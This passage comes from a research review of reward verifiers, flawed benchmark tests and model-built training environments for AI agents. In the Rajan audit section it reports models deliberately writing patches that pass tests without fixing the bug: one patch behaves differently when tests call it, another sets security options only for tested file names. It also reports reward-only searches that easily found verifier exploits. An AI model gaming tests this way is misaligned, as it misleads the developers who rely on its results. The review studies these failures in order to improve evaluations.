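| Checks in place | Wrong calls accepted |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
| + correct tool name | 374 |
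| + correct values | 187 |
| + no extra fields | 124 |
| + no repeated fields | 62 |
| + nothing but the call itself | 0 |

A verifier with only the first check would accept a refund of the wrong item to the wrong card. For arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer helped most, cutting accepted wrong answers from 100 to 28 out of 120.

Exploits were also easy to find. A search using only the verifier's rewards, without access to its code, found one within two tries in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials.

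Ray ran some of the altered arithmetic answers through math-verify, an open-source answer checker, and it accepted 10 of 60 wrong ones. In all ten, the right number appeared somewhere in the text but wasn't marked as the final answer. Whether this is a bug depends on what the developer wants the policy to write. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 answers in the full set, while math-verify could read 90. Ray also found that a JSON checker had rejected all 80 wrong tool calls because it failed to read any of them. A low false-positive rate therefore means little unless the verifier also accepts correct answers.

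### How good are tests written by people?

The best-studied human tests come from SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task uses the tests that developers submitted with their fix. The developers wrote these tests to protect their project from future mistakes, and had no reason to make them fair to someone who solved the problem differently.

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. They flagged 61% for tests that might reject valid solutions. After discarding tasks with serious problems, OpenAI released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

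OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports on a second check, covering 138 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular details of the code. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention, and another 5.1% had other problems.

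In one example, the task was to make a tool show Python type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct fix that calls the function anything else fails before the tests start. In another example, the original fix dealt with three bugs and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, and faulty tests can cause such failures. But it still amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even though three experts had already screened each task.

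OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. A few months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reported that the maintainers had repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks for a new version. The defects included tests that contradicted the instructions or required unstated file names.

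Training sets get less scrutiny than benchmarks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a training set built the same way as SWE-bench. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined every condition a correct fix must meet in 2,001 tasks. If either model flagged a condition as possibly unfair, both wrote an alternative fix and ran the tests on it.

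In 55% of the tasks, the tests rejected a fix that at least one of the models judged to be a reasonable reading of the bug report. Such tasks can be mistaken for difficult ones. Among tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts, 74% had tests that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. In one task, adding one sentence that stated the missing requirement raised the model's score from zero to seven out of eight.

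The 55% may be somewhat too high, since models judged what was reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect conditions without knowing the verdicts, and agreed that 33 required something that neither the report nor the code determined.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 1,854 different patches that had passed. At least 26% were wrong, and the two models couldn't establish that another 37% were correct. Human-written tests for real software can therefore produce a reward about as inaccurate as the one in the worked example, where 32% of rewarded attempts were wrong.

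### The Rajan audit

The first version of *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, June 2026) reported that 25% to 28.5% of audited tasks in two public coding benchmarks accept a wrong solution. This figure is also widely quoted, but a revision in November lowered it.

Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the bug report, the tests and the start of the correct fix for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and asked it to write patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. It seemed to succeed on 14 tasks (28.6%), but on three of them every passing patch turned out to be the correct fix. The revision compares patches with the correct fix by running both on extra inputs, and counts 11 tasks (22.4%). In R2E-Gym, the other collection, the model wrote passing patches for four of 16 tasks (25%). The patches for two of those may also be correct fixes, so the revised count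 is between two and four.

Some of the successful patches blatantly gamed the tests. One checked whether particular tests were calling it and behaved differently if they were. Another set its security options only for the exact file names that appeared in the tests.

The result depends heavily on the attacker. The table shows the share of the 49 tasks for which at least one patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix. The last column counts only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions, because a patch that differs on other inputs may still be a valid alternative.

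| Attacker | Any difference | Difference on an input in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the correct fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

These percentages count every task whose tests accept at least one contrived wrong patch, even if the tests catch every mistake a policy would normally make, so they aren't false-positive rates. To see what tests accept in practice, Rajan examined 873 passing patches from the data used to train an open coding model. Another model classified 6.9% of them as wrong fixes. In a newer collection, the share was 2.3%. Both are far below the 26% in SWE-Gym, but the tasks, the policies and the rules for calling a patch wrong all differ.

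Repaired benchmarks can still have weak tests. Rajan found successful attacks on 23 of 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2 after engineers had spent 404 hours repairing the benchmark.

Rajan also had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests to block the attacks on SWE-bench Verified. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (62%) failed on the correct fix. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one required the opposite of the documented behaviour. A model judge missed most of the problems. In one run it rated seven of eight vulnerable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Rajan also cites SWEPatchTest, another 2026 study in which only 9% of model-written test suites both accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones.

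The results were much better when Rajan kept a test only if the correct fix passed it and the wrong one failed it. Under this rule, a later version of the system produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes. But the rule requires a fix already known to be correct, which a newly invented task may not have.

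## How do language models build environments, and how many work?

A language model can write a simulated shop, with a database and working tools, for about a dollar. But many of the tasks set in such environments are impossible. On 500 websites that a language model generated, a search program found solutions to fewer than half of 6,842 tasks. After other models repaired the sites, it found solutions to 95%.

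Figures like these are hard to compare, because researchers who report that an environment "works" may mean any of three things:

- *The code runs.* Calling the return tool on Mei's order changes the database and doesn't crash.
- *The task can be solved.* Some sequence of permitted actions leads to an outcome that the grader accepts. If the database holds no delivered water bottle, every tool may run perfectly and the refund is still impossible.
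- *The task is worth learning.* The policy succeeds at it sometimes but not always, and what it learns is useful elsewhere. A refund that it already gets right every time teaches it nothing.

### From a description to a running shop

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that needs only a collection of tasks that other researchers had written for training language models, and no existing system. Models, mainly GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B, do nearly all the work. For the refund, the pipeline would work roughly as follows.

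1. **Description.** A model reads the collected tasks and keeps those that depend on stored records. From "I want to return my water bottle", it might infer the order system of an online shop. A program removes descriptions that are nearly the same.
2. **State and rules.** The model lists the kinds of record the shop needs, such as customers, orders and payment cards, and what each contains. It also lists rules, for example that customers can return only delivered items.
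3. **Tools.** It plans tools that look things up, such as one that shows an order, and tools that change something, such as one that returns items.
4. **Class.** It turns the records into the attributes of a Python class, then writes each tool as a method of that class.
5. **Assembly.** A program merges the pieces into one file, discards the file if the syntax is wrong, and extracts the list of tools that the agent will see.
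6. **Trial calls.** Two models test the tools.
7. **Tasks.** A model fills the database with customers and orders, and only then writes a task, so that the task refers to records that exist.
8. **Checks.** A model splits the task into conditions and writes a function for each, which inspects the database at the end. The score is the share of conditions met.

A first draft of the return tool might look like this:

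```python
def return_items(self, order_id, items, card):
    order = self.orders.get(order_id)
    if order is None or order["status"] != "delivered":
        return "error: no delivered order with this number"
    amount = 0
    for item in items:
        order["items"][item]["returned"] = True
        amount += order["items"][item]["price"]
    self.refunds.append((order_id, card, amount))
    return f"refunded {amount}"
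```

The code handles Mei's refund correctly, but it crashes if the agent names an item that isn't in the order, and it pays a second time if the agent returns the same bottle twice. The trial calls are meant to catch such bugs. One model is given the tools and the current records but not the code, and makes 100 calls, some deliberately invalid. A second model reads the tool's code, its response and the change in the database, and checks whether the tool worked correctly.

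Song and colleagues discarded every environment in which fewer than 85% of the trial calls passed, leaving 191 of 266. The most common faults were type and attribute errors, followed by records that became inconsistent with each other. On average, an environment had 19 tools and cost $1.02 to build, including $0.77 for the trial calls. Each task, with its starting data and checks, cost another $0.06.

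The 72% of environments that passed were tested only on their code. A tool that fails 15 calls in 100 may be good enough if most of those calls were invalid ones that a sensible agent seldom makes. Otherwise, it may ruin many attempts, since a typical task takes around 15 steps. Writing the data before the task makes the task more likely to be solvable, but the pipeline never checks this by solving the task. When Song and colleagues later collected example solutions for training, they had to discard attempts at tasks that a model judged impossible.

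The checks also miss some errors and give partial credit to agents that fail. Suppose Mei's refund has four conditions: the bottle was returned, the refund was $54.04, it went to the credit card, and no other item was returned. An agent that returns the whole order and refunds the right card meets two of them and scores 0.5. An agent that apologises and does nothing else still meets the last condition and scores 0.25. An agent that meets all four without asking Mei to confirm scores 1, as it did in τ-bench.

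### Writing the answer before the world

*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) reverses this order. Its system first writes a blueprint containing the solution, the records the solution needs and the criteria for checking it, and then builds the database.

For the refund, the blueprint would first specify the outcome, which is that the bottle is returned and $54.04 goes back to the credit card. It would then specify what to leave out of the request. Mei might ask for the money to go "back where it came from", so that the agent has to look up how she paid. The blueprint might also add a distractor, such as a second water bottle in an order that hasn't arrived. Before building anything, the system confirms that the agent will be able to find every missing detail with its tools.

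The system computes the expected answer by running the solution on the finished database, since the database may not match the plan exactly. If the answer is inconsistent or a record is missing, the system repairs the faulty part and rebuilds.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard such tasks can get. A purchasing manager asks whether suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region are "actually hitting the mark this quarter". The agent has to find 96 deliveries across two pages of tool results and work out that 78 of them (81.25%) were on time. It also has to find the 90% target in a policy table that also lists 85% for a different measure. The right answer is that the suppliers are below target.

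Noronha and colleagues generated 700 office-work tasks and kept 577 after three rounds of repair. Human inspectors then confirmed that each task's answer was reachable and that the grader's criteria matched the task. This standard is stricter than the one for the 191 environments above, so the 82% yield is more impressive than the comparison with 72% suggests. But the quoted cost of $2 to $5 per task excludes the human inspection.

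Starting from the answer doesn't rule out mistakes. In a sample task from the paper, a school psychologist wants to know which elementary schools miss a target of completing 85% of evaluations on time. For one school, the database lists 20 of 24 evaluations as on time, which is 83.3%, but it stores the percentage as 84.6%. The expected answer uses the stored figure. An agent that calculated the percentage itself would report a shortfall of 1.7 percentage points instead of 0.4, and the grader allows an error of only half a point.

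### Translating an existing simulator

A new environment has no original to compare it with, but in other cases an original exists and is too slow. In reinforcement learning on games and simulated robots, the simulator often takes 50% to 90% of the training time. Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026), in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, had a coding agent running on Gemini 3 Flash rewrite such simulators in faster languages. They reported a computing cost below $10 per environment in the March version of the paper.

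They tested each translation at four levels:

- Each component has to work by itself.
- Components have to give the right results together.
- The old and the new simulator have to produce the same observations and rewards at every step when they receive the same random seed and the same actions.
- A policy trained in one simulator has to do equally well in the other.

The component tests made the biggest difference for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. With only the step-by-step comparison, the agent was still failing after 42 rounds of revision. The comparison showed that the two robots moved differently but not why, and the agent kept rewriting code that wasn't at fault. Once it had component tests, it found errors such as a force with the wrong sign and finished in five rounds.

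The largest translation was of Pokémon Showdown, a battle simulator with more than 100,000 lines of code. Training speed rose from 681 to 15.2 million steps per second, and policies won exactly the same share of battles in both versions. Most other speedups were far smaller. The new HalfCheetah, for example, was only 4% faster than the best version engineers had already written.

The evidence that the old and new versions match is also weaker for HalfCheetah. Karten and colleagues set a margin of 100 points for calling two versions equivalent. Policies trained in the new version averaged 1,026 points in that version and 1,133 in the existing one. They count the test as passed even though the gap is 107 points.

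People wrote the prompts and designed the tests, but wrote none of the simulator code. For four of the five environments, an original simulator supplied the right answer for every step, a check that isn't available for a newly invented shop. The fifth, a card game, had no original simulator, so the agent collected the rules from the web, wrote a slow version in Python and translated it into a fast one. The tests can show that the fast version matches the slow one, but not that the slow one has the rules of the game right.

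### How many tasks on a model-built website can be solved?

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, August 2026) gives the fullest count of defects in generated environments. (This Zhang was not involved in the studies of rubrics and tests.) The paper covers 500 websites that a language model generated, including shops, banks, social networks and government services. Each had 15 to 30 pages and a database. The sites averaged 12.4 defects each, of four types.

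| Type of defect | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | A page, link or menu is missing | The link to the checkout leads nowhere |
| Semantic | Content is invalid | The price field contains "TBD" |
| Consistency | Two pages contradict each other | A product costs $49 in the list and $59 on its own page |
| Feasibility | A step that the task needs is missing | Nobody can click the "Add to cart" button |

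To test whether each task could be solved, a program tried every possible sequence of actions from the starting page, up to a fixed number of steps. A task counted as feasible if any sequence reached a state that met its completion check, and as blocked otherwise. By this measure, 48.6% of the tasks were feasible.

One task was to buy a wireless mouse for less than $30. The pages looked fine, but the site had no route to the cart. The mouse cost $24.99 in the product list and $34.99 on its own page. Clicking "Add to cart" changed the display but left the stored cart empty. The completion check required an order marked as placed, but no button on the site marked one, so a policy in training would fail the task whatever it did.

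Semantic defects were the most common, but most did little harm because an agent can usually work around something like a nonsensical product description. Feasibility defects were rarer but blocked tasks most often. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by putting defects back into repaired sites, one kind at a time, and training a policy on each version. Missing submit buttons, unreachable forms and completion checks that nothing could satisfy lowered the policy's success most. Cutting off a required page also did serious damage. Faults in how an action updated the database did too, because they corrupted the reward.

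### Why simple checks missed most of the defects

Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of finding and repairing defects. They labelled 1,286 defects on 80 of the sites by hand to measure how well each method detected them.

| Method | Share of defects found | Share of reports that were correct | Feasible tasks after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | – | 48.6% |
| Fixed rules | 39% | 96% | 53.2% |
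| One GPT-4 reviewer | 67% | 78% | 70.4% |
| Majority vote of five reviews | 74% | 83% | 79.6% |
| General multi-agent system (AutoGen) | 80% | 87% | 88.7% |
| Full system | 87% | 92% | 94.8% |

When a fixed rule flags an error, such as a link to a page that doesn't exist, the error is almost always real. But these rules test pages and records separately, so they miss a checkout button that never marks the order as placed. Finding that error requires following the purchase from beginning to end.

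A single GPT-4 reviewer found more problems, but more than a fifth of its reports were wrong, and some of these false reports led to changes in things that weren't broken. Running five reviews and taking a vote helped less than might be expected for five times the work.

The full system begins with the fixed rules and adds four GPT-4 reviewers, one for each type of defect. When one reviewer finds a problem, it alerts the others whose areas it could affect. A broken link, for example, goes to the reviewer that traces tasks. The system then repairs defects in order of dependence, fixing a missing cart page before a missing button on that page, and rechecks nearby parts. Three rounds raised the share of feasible tasks to 90.7%.

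Extra computing power explains only part of the improvement. A cut-down version that used about as many tokens as the single reviewer still reached 87.4%, compared with the single reviewer's 70.4%. Repaired sites still had an average of 3.3 defects each, of which fewer than one blocked a task.

The 94.8% has an obvious weakness, because it comes from the same kind of search that the system used to decide when a site was repaired. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a second search program, which found 92.9% of a sample of tasks feasible, and replayed some tasks by hand, which gave 91.7%. They did the replays themselves, but the three figures are close enough that the improvement is almost certainly real.

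The search shows only that some series of actions satisfies the completion check, which may not match the instruction. If the check accepted any placed order, for example, the task of buying a mouse would count as feasible even if the agent bought a keyboard. Finding such errors, like those in test suites, requires a separate comparison of the check with the instruction.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably leave fewer tasks blocked initially. With a newer model, the ranking of the methods would probably change less than the exact percentages.

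### What repair did for the trained policy

Zhang and colleagues trained a very small policy, with fewer than 10 million parameters, on the sites. It completed 58.7% of tasks on new synthetic sites when training used the full system, and 38.5% when training left out the reviewer that traces tasks.

They also tried the policy on three benchmarks that people had built, using only tasks it could do from a page's text.

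| Training | WebArena | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired sites, reward only for finishing | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired sites, reward for progress as well | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

On WebShop and MiniWoB++, rewarding only task completion produced more than half of the gain. The rest came from adding partial credit, for example for putting the right product in the cart, which the system checks in the database. On WebArena, the gain from rewarding only completion was small enough to be due to chance.

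Partial credit helped much less on unrepaired sites, because the database often didn't record what the agent had done.

### A model as the world, or as its users

Instead of writing code, a developer can also have a language model simulate the website by describing what each click does. Zhang and colleagues also tested this method, and found that a model simulating every step matched a reference run 97.1% of the time. That is more consistent than the method is reputed to be, but it was slow, running 210 episodes an hour.

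Their own sites combine code with a language model. Code handles scrolling, typing and moving between pages. When an action should change the database, such as placing an order, the model proposes the change, and code rejects it if it touches the wrong fields or breaks a rule. This setup matched the reference 96.3% of the time and ran 1,820 episodes an hour. Without the code's check, it matched only 88.2% of the time. For Mei's refund, the check might stop the model from returning all her items when the agent had named only the bottle.

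Simulating people is harder, because no database holds the right answer. Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, using data from four earlier studies, three on quitting smoking and one on mental well-being. In each study, an app had to learn which kind of support to offer a user. The researchers told a language model about a user, such as someone who is confident about quitting but doesn't much want feedback from a person, and which support the app had given. They then asked it to predict how much effort the user would make and how the user's attitude would change.

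They then trained policies on the models' answers and tested the policies in a simulation based on the real participants. Every policy beat the weakest baseline, which was random choice or the worst possible policy. Only one came close to the best possible policy, and only in one of the four studies. In the well-being study, just one of the five models produced a policy that did better than one that ignored users' reactions.

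The researchers also asked people, many of them students, to make the same predictions. The best models did about as well as the people. But just 40 to 200 real observations of each kind of support gave a more accurate picture of users than any model or the human raters. Generating more than about 200 simulated observations of each kind hardly helped.

All five were open models from 2024, the largest with 70 billion parameters, so a current model might do better. But people did no better with the same descriptions, so the descriptions probably left out much of what matters. Some raters said they would have needed to know more about the person. A simulated Mei is a much easier case, because her instruction states exactly what she wants.

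### NVIDIA's star-counting environment

In July 2026, NVIDIA described how OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent running GPT-5.5, had built an environment and trained a small vision model, Qwen3-VL-2B, in it. The task was to count the stars of each colour in an image. Training raised the model's accuracy from 25.0% to 96.9%.

The researcher made most of the important decisions in only a few typed sentences. In the first request, the researcher named the task, pointed the agent to an existing environment about clicking on circles to imitate, and asked for images of different sizes and several examples to look at. In the second, the researcher chose the model, the training method and a five-hour limit, and asked the agent to measure the model's accuracy before training it. The agent also had written instructions from NVIDIA on how to run experiments, keep notes and use the rented machine. The agent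 did the programming, the debugging and the training runs.

Counting stars, unlike customer service, is close to an ideal case for automation because the program that draws the stars also determines the answer. If it draws seven red stars, the answer is seven, so every task has a solution and grading needs no judgement.

The result is also limited evidence about reinforcement learning, because the request asked for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from correct answers instead of scores. NVIDIA nevertheless presents the project as reinforcement learning research. The 96.9% shows that the environment produced good examples, but not how well it would have worked with a reward or whether the model got better at counting anything other than stars.

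### Which tasks are worth learning?

Once the star-counting model reaches 96.9% accuracy, further training in the environment can improve it only slightly, even though the code still runs and the tasks are still solvable. If every image were equally hard, all eight attempts in a group would be correct about 78% of the time, and those groups would give GRPO no training signal.

Researchers have studied this standard least. Li and colleagues found in their survey that methods for checking correctness are well established, but that there is much less work on whether environments are varied, complex and realistic enough. Whether a task is worth learning also depends on the policy, so the answer can change after the environment is built.

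Repeated attempts at a task give a rough indication of whether it is useful for training, because training requires attempts that differ in quality. On 50 of the tasks that Song and colleagues generated, Qwen3-8B scored 58 out of 100 on average, and 69 when they took the best of eight attempts at each task, so its attempts did differ.

Noronha and colleagues measured the difficulty of each office task by running Claude Opus 4.6 on it eight times. They called a task hard if the average score was below 0.3, easy if it was 0.8 or more, and medium in between. Two groups of tasks differed in how vague the requests were, how many distractors they had and how many steps of reasoning they needed.

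| Tasks | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human experts | 21.5% | 12.4% | 66.1% |
| AutoGym, easier settings | 10.0% | 34.7% | 55.3% |
| AutoGym, harder settings, before repair | 57.0% | 13.0% | 30.0% |
| AutoGym, harder settings, after repair | 39.0% | 10.0% | 51.0% |

About 200 of the 350 tasks in the harder group looked hard before repair, but only about 109 did afterwards. Much of the apparent difficulty had come from broken databases, wrong answers and faulty graders, just as unfair tests had made some SWE-Gym tasks look hard.

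Even after repair, tasks from the harder settings may not make a better training set than tasks from the easier ones. Only a tenth of the harder settings' tasks were of medium difficulty, although Noronha and colleagues describe these tasks as concentrated near the limit of the model's ability. The model nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed at the rest. The easier settings produced more than three times the share of medium-difficulty tasks. Hard tasks can still be valuable if the model being trained occasionally solves one.

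Training on tasks is the surest way to find out whether they are worth learning. Noronha and colleagues did this on a small scale, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 600 instruction-following tasks. Its reward rose steadily over 500 steps of GRPO. The model clearly learned something, but they report reward only on the training tasks, so what it learned may not help on other tasks.

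## Does training in model-built environments carry over to tests made by people?

Training in model-built environments carries over to some extent, as several language models have improved on tests that other people designed. The largest gains came from imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, while reinforcement learning on generated rewards has added up to about 12 points on a benchmark. None of the main studies compared its environments with a matched set built by people, so it is unclear whether the generated ones are worse, or by how much.

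### Why a gain on generated tasks proves little

Suppose a policy trains on refunds in a model-generated shop, and its success rate there rises from 30% to 70%. It may have become better at handling refunds, but it may also have learned that customers in this shop always give their order number in the first message, or that the grader never checks whether they confirmed the refund. New tasks from the same generator won't show which, because they probably share the same customer habits and grading gaps.

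Jiaxin Zhang (2026), in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, distinguishes the *in-domain score*, measured on generated tasks like those used in training, from *transfer*, measured on a human-built benchmark the policy never trained on. The two can differ sharply. In Zhang's example, training on Endless Terminals, a set of generated command-line tasks, greatly improved scores on similar generated tasks, but scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 stayed low unless the model had first imitated successful attempts.

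In *LegoEnv*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning on generated office tasks and tested it at intervals on AutomationBench, a separate set of 600 business workflows. Its pass rate on AutomationBench reached 38% to 41% within 40 steps and stayed in that range for the remaining 212, while its reward on the generated tasks kept rising. Anyone watching only the reward would have thought the model was still getting better at office work.

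A held-out test can also mislead if the generated tasks happen to resemble it. Zhang notes that few teams measure this overlap.

### Two ways to learn from an environment

In supervised fine-tuning (imitation), a teacher model attempts the generated tasks, and a student model learns to reproduce the attempts that the grader marks as successful. The student gets no examples from tasks the teacher never solves. Reinforcement learning has no teacher, so improvement on the tests is more direct evidence that the generated rewards are good.

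The table separates the two for three systems. BFCL tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right inputs. τ²-bench is the successor to τ-bench. ACEBench also tests tool use over several steps. MCP-Universe gives agents real tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to software.

| System and base model | Environments used | Held-out test | Start | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
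|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model, Qwen3-8B | 526, with 3,315 tasks | BFCL v3 | 53.8 | – | 65.9 |
| | | τ²-bench | 26.4 | – | 33.5 |
| | | MCP-Universe | 6.7 | – | 11.2 |
| ASTRA, Qwen3-32B | One per question | BFCL v3, multi-turn part | 47.9 | 52.1 | 64.3 |
| | | τ²-bench | 49.7 | 52.3 | 63.7 |
| | | ACEBench | 59.8 | 67.7 | 71.9 |
| LegoEnv, Qwen3.5-27B | 5,229 successful attempts | AutomationBench | 3.2 | 23.2 | – |
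| LegoEnv, Qwen3.6-27B | 6,110 successful attempts | AutomationBench | 16.0 | 32.0 | – |
| LegoEnv, Qwen3.8-27B | 1,516, with one task each | AutomationBench | 37.6 | – | 40.3 |

The teams used different versions and settings of the benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

### What reinforcement learning contributes

Agent World Model is the clearest case because its training had no imitation stage. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers gave GPT-5 the names of 100 popular websites and had it invent 1,000 applications, including shops, travel services and social networks. For each application, GPT-5 wrote ten tasks, then a database with the records those tasks needed, then about 35 tools. It also wrote code that compares the database before and after an attempt. Each part went through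 up to five rounds of running the code and fixing errors.

During training, GPT-5 read each attempt and the database comparison, then scored the attempt 1 for success, 0.1 for partial success and 0 otherwise. A badly formatted tool call ended the attempt with a score of −1. The policies were Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

All three models improved overall on all three benchmarks, but mostly on the easier parts. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 53.6 to 80.3 on the BFCL tasks that needed the fewest tool calls, but only from 43.9 to 45.0 on those that needed the most. Its gain on MCP-Universe amounts to solving 20 of 179 tasks instead of 12.

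Some of the BFCL gain may come from practice with the interface. Wang and colleagues adapted the benchmarks so that the agent reached every tool through two general commands, one that lists the tools and one that calls them. A model new to these commands could fail simple tasks even if it understood them.

The gain also depended on how much history the agent saw and how its reward was computed, so the same environments could produce a large gain or none. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 64.5 on BFCL when it saw only the last few turns of its history in both training and testing. With the full history in both, it scored 55.4, barely above the untrained model's 54.9. It scored 55.7 when the reward came from the code alone and 51.9 when it came from a judge without the code.

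DeepSeek built its environments in the opposite order, starting with the data. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an agent that received a category such as trip planning, collected real data from the web into a database and wrote tools for using it. The agent then proposed an easy task, with a solution and a function to check it, and made the task harder step by step. The solution could reach the database only through the tools, which ensured that an agent could solve the task too. DeepSeek kept the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, leaving 1,827 environments and 4,417 tasks.

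The company then trained a supervised fine-tuned version of the model with reinforcement learning on these tasks alone. Scores rose substantially on τ²-bench, MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark, another benchmark with MCP tools. This experiment is better evidence than the finished model's scores, because the synthesised tasks made up only about 5% of the agent tasks in that model's full training.

ASTRA uses both methods in sequence. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, first had models imitate attempts that used tools from 1,585 servers, some of them real and others simulated by a language model. For reinforcement learning, a language model split each question into sub-questions with known answers and wrote a Python tool that returned each answer. If the agent solves $\hat{n}$ of $n$ sub-questions with $c$ tool calls, its reward is approximately

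$$\frac{2pr}{p+r}, \qquad r = \frac{\hat{n}}{n}, \quad p = \frac{\hat{n}}{c}$$

An agent that solves three of four sub-questions with six calls has $r = 0.75$ and $p = 0.5$, so it earns 0.6. When the reward was $r$ alone, the agent made more and more calls until training collapsed, and when it was $p$ alone, the agent made too few calls and training collapsed later.

Reinforcement learning raised the 32-billion-parameter model's scores by about 12 points on BFCL and 11 on τ²-bench, far more than imitation had. On ACEBench, imitation added 7.9 points and reinforcement learning 4.2. Reinforcement learning started from the imitation-trained model, so these figures don't show how much it would have added alone.

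LegoEnv's gain from reinforcement learning, 37.6% to 40.3%, is much weaker evidence. Jiang and colleagues compared evaluations of the trained model at various steps with evaluations of the untrained one, and only one of 18 comparisons was significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. The trained model scored higher in 16 of the 18, but the comparisons reuse the same evaluations, so they aren't independent. A small real gain is plausible, and it would be interesting because DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wrote the graders, itself scored only 32.3% on AutomationBench.

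### What imitation contributes

LegoEnv's gains from imitation are much larger and clearly real. Its pipeline collects tools from the code of open-source applications, records from public datasets, and goals and business rules from published descriptions of workflows. A language model combines these into a task with a grader and a reference solution. The grader must reject the starting state and accept the result of the solution. For example, a task might be to pay all invoices over $10,000 that a manager has approved.

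The teacher was Qwen3.8-27B, the same model that later went through reinforcement learning. It attempted each task eight times, and the students learned from up to three successful attempts per task. One student, Qwen3.6-27B, rose from 42.5% to 68.5% on MCP-Mark and from 16.0% to 32.0% on AutomationBench, closing about three quarters of the gap to its teacher's 37.6%. Imitation also raised scores on BFCL's multi-turn tasks by 8.7 points on average in the work of Song and colleagues, whose pipeline built the 191 environments described earlier.

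To find out how much the choice of environments mattered, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 2,229 successful attempts from each of five pipelines, keeping the teacher and training method the same.

| Source of the environments | AutomationBench | MCP-Mark |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 16.0% | 42.5% |
| EnvCraft | 15.8% | 59.1% |
| EnvScaler (Song and colleagues) | 16.8% | 61.4% |
| EnvFactory | 20.4% | 63.8% |
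| Agent World Model | 21.5% | 63.8% |
| LegoEnv | 29.5% | 72.4% |

On MCP-Mark, even the weakest set added 16.6 points, more than half the gain from LegoEnv's set. Much of LegoEnv's gain therefore probably comes from the student copying the teacher's general way of using tools, which it could learn in almost any environment. On AutomationBench, the choice of environments mattered more, since two of the five sets made almost no difference.

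LegoEnv may lead partly because its tasks resemble those in the test. Its environments and AutomationBench share no applications, but both consist of business workflows with rules that the agent has to find. The comparison also used only the code half of Agent World Model's grader, and Wang and colleagues had found that half weaker than the full version.

### Would environments built by people have worked better?

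Agent World Model, ASTRA and LegoEnv don't answer this question directly, because none trained the same model on a similar number of human-built environments. Papers usually compare the trained model with an untrained one or with one trained on other generated environments. *Envs-FORGE* (2026), for example, compares four synthetic sources of 100 environments each.

DeepSeek's experiment included a partial control, a version of the model whose reinforcement learning took place only in search and coding environments. This version did not improve on the three tool-use benchmarks. Because search and coding are different kinds of work from the tasks in those benchmarks, the result shows that practice has to be relevant, but not how synthesised tool-use tasks compare with human-made ones.

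Jiang and colleagues tested the value of human material more directly by replacing one type at a time with material invented by a model. The student scored 30.3% on AutomationBench when trained with the real material, 28.0% with invented records, and 27.3% with invented goals. In all three versions, a model wrote the requests and the graders. Real material seems to help a little, although each score comes from a single training run.

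The closest thing to a matched control is a study of search whose synthetic environments were made without a language model. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to generate fictional people, short articles about them, and questions such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?" They trained four small models by reinforcement learning on about 55,000 of these questions and, separately, on 55,000 questions from two human-made collections about Wikipedia.

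Training in fictional worlds transferred surprisingly well, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score on FRAMES, a difficult benchmark about real facts, from 16.2 to 35.4. Training on human-made questions worked better on older benchmarks that draw on the same 2018 version of Wikipedia as those questions. On newer benchmarks, this advantage shrank for every model and disappeared for the two Qwen models. Kabra and colleagues think that training on real facts lets a model rely on what it remembers instead of learning to search. Human-made data is therefore not always better, though it may be for customer service, where realistic requests and rules probably matter more.

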